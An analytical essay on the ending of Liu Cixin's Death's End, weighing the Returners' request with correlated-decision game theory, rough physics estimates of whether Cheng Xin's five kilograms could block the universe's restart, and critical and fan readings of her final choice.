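Another possible reason to cooperate is that similar reasoners are likely to make the same choice. Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* explains this with a game adapted from Douglas Hofstadter. Twenty people receive the same letter, and each must choose to cooperate or defect without consulting the others. Each cooperator adds $2 to the payoff of each of the other 19, and each defector adds $5 to their own. Defecting earns a player $5 more whatever the others do, but everyone gets $38 if all 20 cooperate and only $5 if all 20 defect.

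The letter also tells the participants that they think alike about such problems. Oesterheld argues that they should cooperate, because a participant who does so should expect more of the others to do the same. The similarity does not have to be perfect. The expected gain from cooperating is $38 times the increase in the probability that each of the others cooperates, so it exceeds the $5 sacrifice once that increase is above about 13 percentage points.

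The same reasoning would change the Returners' problem. A civilization that values the new universe ten times as much as its own place in it should return its mass if a restart is at least a tenth more likely given that it returns the mass than given that it keeps it, for example 55 percent instead of 50. One contribution among 10,000 could hardly cause such a difference, but the decision to return might raise the probability that much as evidence of what thousands of similar civilizations will decide.

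Correlation between their decisions can help even civilizations that care only about their own survival, but they cannot all return their mass, because then nobody would be left to enter the next universe. With a 99 percent threshold, each would do best to use a random device that gives it about a 0.84 percent chance of keeping its mass. The universe would then have a 96 percent chance of restarting, and each civilization would have a 0.8 percent chance of living to see it. They would have to follow the device's result, though, and more than 99 percent of them would die by doing so.

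The main objection is that one civilization's choice does not cause any other's. The others will return or keep their mass regardless, so a civilization does better by keeping its own unless its choice decides whether the universe restarts. Oesterheld accepts that there is no causal influence and that defecting remains the dominant choice even against exact copies of oneself, but finds the argument for defecting much less attractive in that case. The disagreement is over whether to judge a choice only by its effects or also by what it indicates about the choices of others. Someone who counts only effects will not return mass on these grounds, however similar the other civilizations are.

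Someone who accepts the argument still has to judge how similar the civilizations are. Oesterheld thinks the argument has few implications for dealings between people on Earth, who usually have better evidence about each other than their own decisions. It is stronger for civilizations sealed in mini-universes, which have very little other evidence. But they evolved separately and may make decisions in quite different ways. They probably do share a long habit of distrust, since that is how they survived the dark forest, and a civilization that keeps its mass out of habit isn't considering whether its decision is correlated with the others' decisions.

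## The few kilograms Cheng Xin leaves behind

Cheng Xin and Guan Yifan leave the globe of fish in Universe 647, along with a computer that holds a record of the Earth and Trisolaran civilizations. The blog post *Liu's "Death's End" (2010)* (2021) likens the computer to a message in a bottle, because it will stay in the emptied mini-universe and pass automatically into the new universe after the restart.

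The novel and most accounts of it give the mass they leave as five kilograms, though the review site SFcrowsnest mentions ten. In a passage reproduced on the quotation site Quotewise, Guan Yifan says that the great universe will still collapse without the five kilograms, but he privately thinks that a single missing atom might be enough to prevent the collapse.

### Can five kilograms matter?

Five kilograms is about one part in 2 × 10⁵² of the ordinary matter in the observable universe. At the critical density, five kilograms is the average mass in a cube of space 840,000 kilometres on a side, which is more than twice the distance from the Earth to the Moon.

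Guan Yifan worries because nature can be extraordinarily precise. He reflects that life needed the constants of physics to match to within "a billion-billionth". But a billion-billionth of the universe's matter is 10³⁵ kilograms, the mass of 50,000 Suns. Even if a collapse required the universe's mass to be right to that precision, five kilograms would almost certainly make no difference.

Under ordinary gravity, five kilograms could decide whether a universe of matter collapses only if the universe's density exceeded the critical density by less than one part in 2 × 10⁵². Distances would then grow by a factor of more than 10⁵², and the expansion would last at least 6 × 10⁸⁸ years before reversing. The blog's synopsis gives the planned wait inside Universe 647 as ten years. Even if each of those years equals ten billion years outside, the residents would have to wait more than 10⁷⁸ years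 for such a collapse, so the restart would come too late for anyone in a mini-universe.

The novel may have stricter rules, because the "precise amount of mass" in its theory of the Big Bang could be exact to the atom. In that case the fish and the computer would prevent the restart, but so would a speck of dust left in any other mini-universe. What Cheng Xin leaves behind would change the outcome only if every other civilization had returned everything.

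LizBoBiz, a reader in MetaFilter's discussion of *Death's End*, wondered in 2023 whether Cheng Xin had prevented the universe's rebirth, and thought that would be "very in-character" after her other terrible decisions. The complaint has some merit, because any harm would affect everyone and Guan Yifan keeps his doubt to himself.

But the five kilograms Cheng Xin leaves behind are very unlikely to prevent the restart. Suppose there are 10,000 mini-universes, each with 1.5 billion kilograms of soil, and the amount the restart needs back is equally likely to be anything up to their total. The chance that the missing five kilograms make the restart fail is then about one in three trillion. That risk is worth taking for anyone who thinks a record of two lost civilizations adds more than a three-trillionth to the value of a new universe.

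### If every civilization kept five kilograms

Cheng Xin can hardly claim an exception that others may not have. If every civilization holds the same mass and keeps the same fraction of it, the great universe lacks that fraction of the total, however many civilizations there are. Cheng Xin leaves behind five kilograms out of 1.5 billion, or one part in 300 million, so 300 million civilizations would have to do the same to hold back as much as a single Keeper.

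If the restart needs 99 percent of the missing mass, these exceptions would use up about a three-millionth of the margin. But civilizations may disagree about what counts as small. One percent of such a mini-universe is 15,000 tonnes, enough for a museum or a large ship. If every civilization kept slightly more than that, the restart would fail even if none of them were outright Keepers.

The five kilograms Cheng Xin leaves behind hold fish and a record but no people, though that much mass might be enough to save lives. A human brain weighs about 1.4 kilograms, and the Trisolarans needed only Yun Tianming's to revive him. A civilization that could pack a few brains or embryos with a machine to revive them could return nearly all its mass and still reach the next universe. The machine would have to be very light, but this would remove most of the conflict between survival and the restart.

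### Whether the universe restarts

Liu ends the novel without revealing whether the universe restarts. Sean, in *[Spoilers] What do you think happened next?*, asked other readers on Goodreads whether the next universe would repeat the dark forest. One reader replied that Liu has said the universe did restart, despite the missing five kilograms, but cited no interview or date, so this is only a reader's report.

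The best-known continuation of *Death's End* also has the universe restart. Li Jun, under the pen name Baoshu, wrote *The Redemption of Time* as fan fiction in three weeks, soon after Liu Cixin's novel appeared. A Chinese publisher released it in 2011 with Liu Cixin's permission, and Ken Liu's English translation followed in 2019. In Baoshu's story, Sophon tells Cheng Xin that the five kilograms will alter the next universe. After the Big Crunch, history repeats with differences. The three suns of the Trisolaran system move in stable orbits, Cheng Xin is a boy, and Yun Tianming is reborn as Liu Cixin, who begins to write *The Three-Body Problem*.

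Baoshu treats the missing mass as a small change in the starting conditions. That suits the trilogy, since three bodies moving under gravity are a standard example of a system in which tiny differences grow into large ones. But his book is weak evidence of what Liu intended. In the foreword, Baoshu makes "no claim" that it belongs to the canon. He also blames the loss of dimensions on one ancient being, the Lurker, while Liu blames wars among many civilizations, so in Baoshu's version the ruin of the universe is no longer a failure of cooperation.

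### Reversal or empty gesture

In an exchange with Theodore McCombs, Mark Springer reads the ending as a reversal of dark forest logic. Suspicion and self-interest once kept civilizations alive, but now only cooperation and self-sacrifice can restart the universe. Springer thinks this finally vindicates Cheng Xin's idealism. McCombs sees the same structure in present-day moral problems, where populations do good or harm through many choices that each make little difference.

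Springer is right about what the universe needs, but self-interest still matters because a civilization can gain by free riding. Cheng Xin's one good decision also doesn't vindicate her earlier ones, because her mercy as Swordholder still opened the Earth to attack.

Sources also disagree about how much she sacrifices at the end. Springer writes that the mini-universes die along with the great universe, but the blog post *Liu's "Death's End" (2010)* says the couple could live comfortably in Universe 647 whatever happens outside, which would mean they give up much more.

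Liu's essay on the novel, *Chinese Literature and Apocalyptic SF* (Reactor magazine, 2016), doesn't mention the restart but supports part of Springer's reading. Liu says Cheng Xin represents the morals that people today agree are correct. He writes that science fiction can make what is noble turn dark, "and vice versa", by changing the premises of a fictional world. Mercy that is disastrous when an enemy can exploit it may save the universe once its survival depends on giving mass back.

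Liu also admits that it is unrealistic for a few saviours to control a world's fate, but says there seemed to be no other way to write the book. The Returners' request departs from this approach because no single character can decide whether the universe restarts.

In *The Dark Forest and Its Discontents*, a review for the Los Angeles Review of Books, Berard (2018) finds "no real solution" to the dark forest. Berard mainly criticizes Liu for presenting compassion as feminine and as a liability. Cheng Xin's compassion twice leads to disaster, and after the first, men stop the invaders. This is a fair account of those two decisions but a poor one of her last, when she gives mass back. The hard-headed choice there is to keep one's mass, and if too many civilizations do so, the universe dies. The review does not mention the Returners.

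Many Chinese readers judge Cheng Xin harshly. The Chinese fan encyclopedia Moegirlpedia discusses her in connection with a misogynistic insult for people who put those they care about above everyone else's rights and are generous at others' expense. Zhang describes Chinese online debates in which people use the trilogy to argue that morality and democracy, cast as feminine, bring destruction, while reason and autocracy, cast as masculine, bring survival. The ending undermines that division, because survival now depends on a moral choice, and Cheng Xin gives up her own shelter to make it. The insult comes closest to fitting her decision to keep the five kilograms, since others share the risk.

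Trębicki (2023) offers the bleakest scholarly reading in *Cixin Liu's The Remembrance of Earth's Past Trilogy*, which compares Liu's novels with Dan Simmons's *Hyperion Cantos*. In Simmons's books, empathy is a physical principle of the universe, and the heroine's sacrifice saves humanity. Trębicki argues that sacrifice and compassion in Liu's "soulless universe" are empty gestures, which readers may admire but which cannot change how things end.

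The returned mass is awkward for this view because returning enough of it would restart the universe, which gives sacrifice a physical effect. Trębicki could answer that one civilization's share is still very unlikely to decide the outcome. Cheng Xin's own act would then remain a gesture, even though such acts together would have a physical effect.

Some readers see the trilogy as a study of competition that destroys what all the competitors value. Each dimensional weapon helps its user but damages the universe for everyone, and Liu, in his essay, calls the laws of physics that remain "the leftover mess from a feast of the gods". The mini-universes continue the pattern, because these shelters from a ruined universe stop it from recovering. This reading explains how the crisis arose better than it explains the response, since if competition always won, there would be no Returners to send the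 message and nobody would comply with it.

### Who inherits the next universe

Another reader who answered Sean predicts that cooperation will undo itself. The argument has four steps:

1. Some people are inclined to help strangers, and others are not.
2. The selfless return their mass and die, while the selfish stay in their mini-universes.
3. If enough mass comes back, the universe restarts, and only the selfish are there to enter it.
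4. They behave in the new universe as they did in the old one, and the dark forest begins again.

The effect could be large even if selfishness is rare. Suppose that 50 of 10,000 civilizations are selfish and keep their mass. The other 9,950 try to return theirs, but each has a 0.1 percent chance of failing, so about ten fail. With a threshold of 99 percent, the universe restarts with about 60 survivors, and the selfish share has risen from 0.5 percent to 83 percent.

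The same reader adds that humans would arrive too late for any golden age. Civilizations from the ten-dimensional era would have used mini-universes to escape the first loss of a dimension, and others would have done the same at each later loss. Humans can live only in three dimensions, or perhaps four, and by the time the new universe had been reduced to that many, it would already be a dark forest.

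The reader assumes that the trait is inherited, and speaks of "selfless" and "selfish" genes. But a civilization's decision may depend more on its institutions or knowledge, which can change many times over the life of a universe. The reader also assumes that Keepers are selfish, though some may have missed the message or doubted it. If all 10,000 civilizations were selfless, the ten or so survivors would have survived by accident, and there would be no selection. The argument also leaves out civilizations that evolve in the new universe and inherit nothing from the old one, although any Keepers would have a long head start on them.

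Selfless founders might not stay at peace either. If their weapons almost never failed, even a slight fear of a hostile neighbour could bring back the dark forest without any selection. With less reliable weapons, even selfish civilizations may find it safer to leave each other alone. Selection matters most between these extremes, where the outcome depends on what each side expects of the other.

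Cheng Xin's record partly answers the selection argument, which assumes that only survivors can influence the next universe. A small computer could carry a civilization's history there, along with its reasons for returning its mass. But somebody would have to find the record and take it seriously, and the Keepers, who have already ignored one message, are the most likely to find it.
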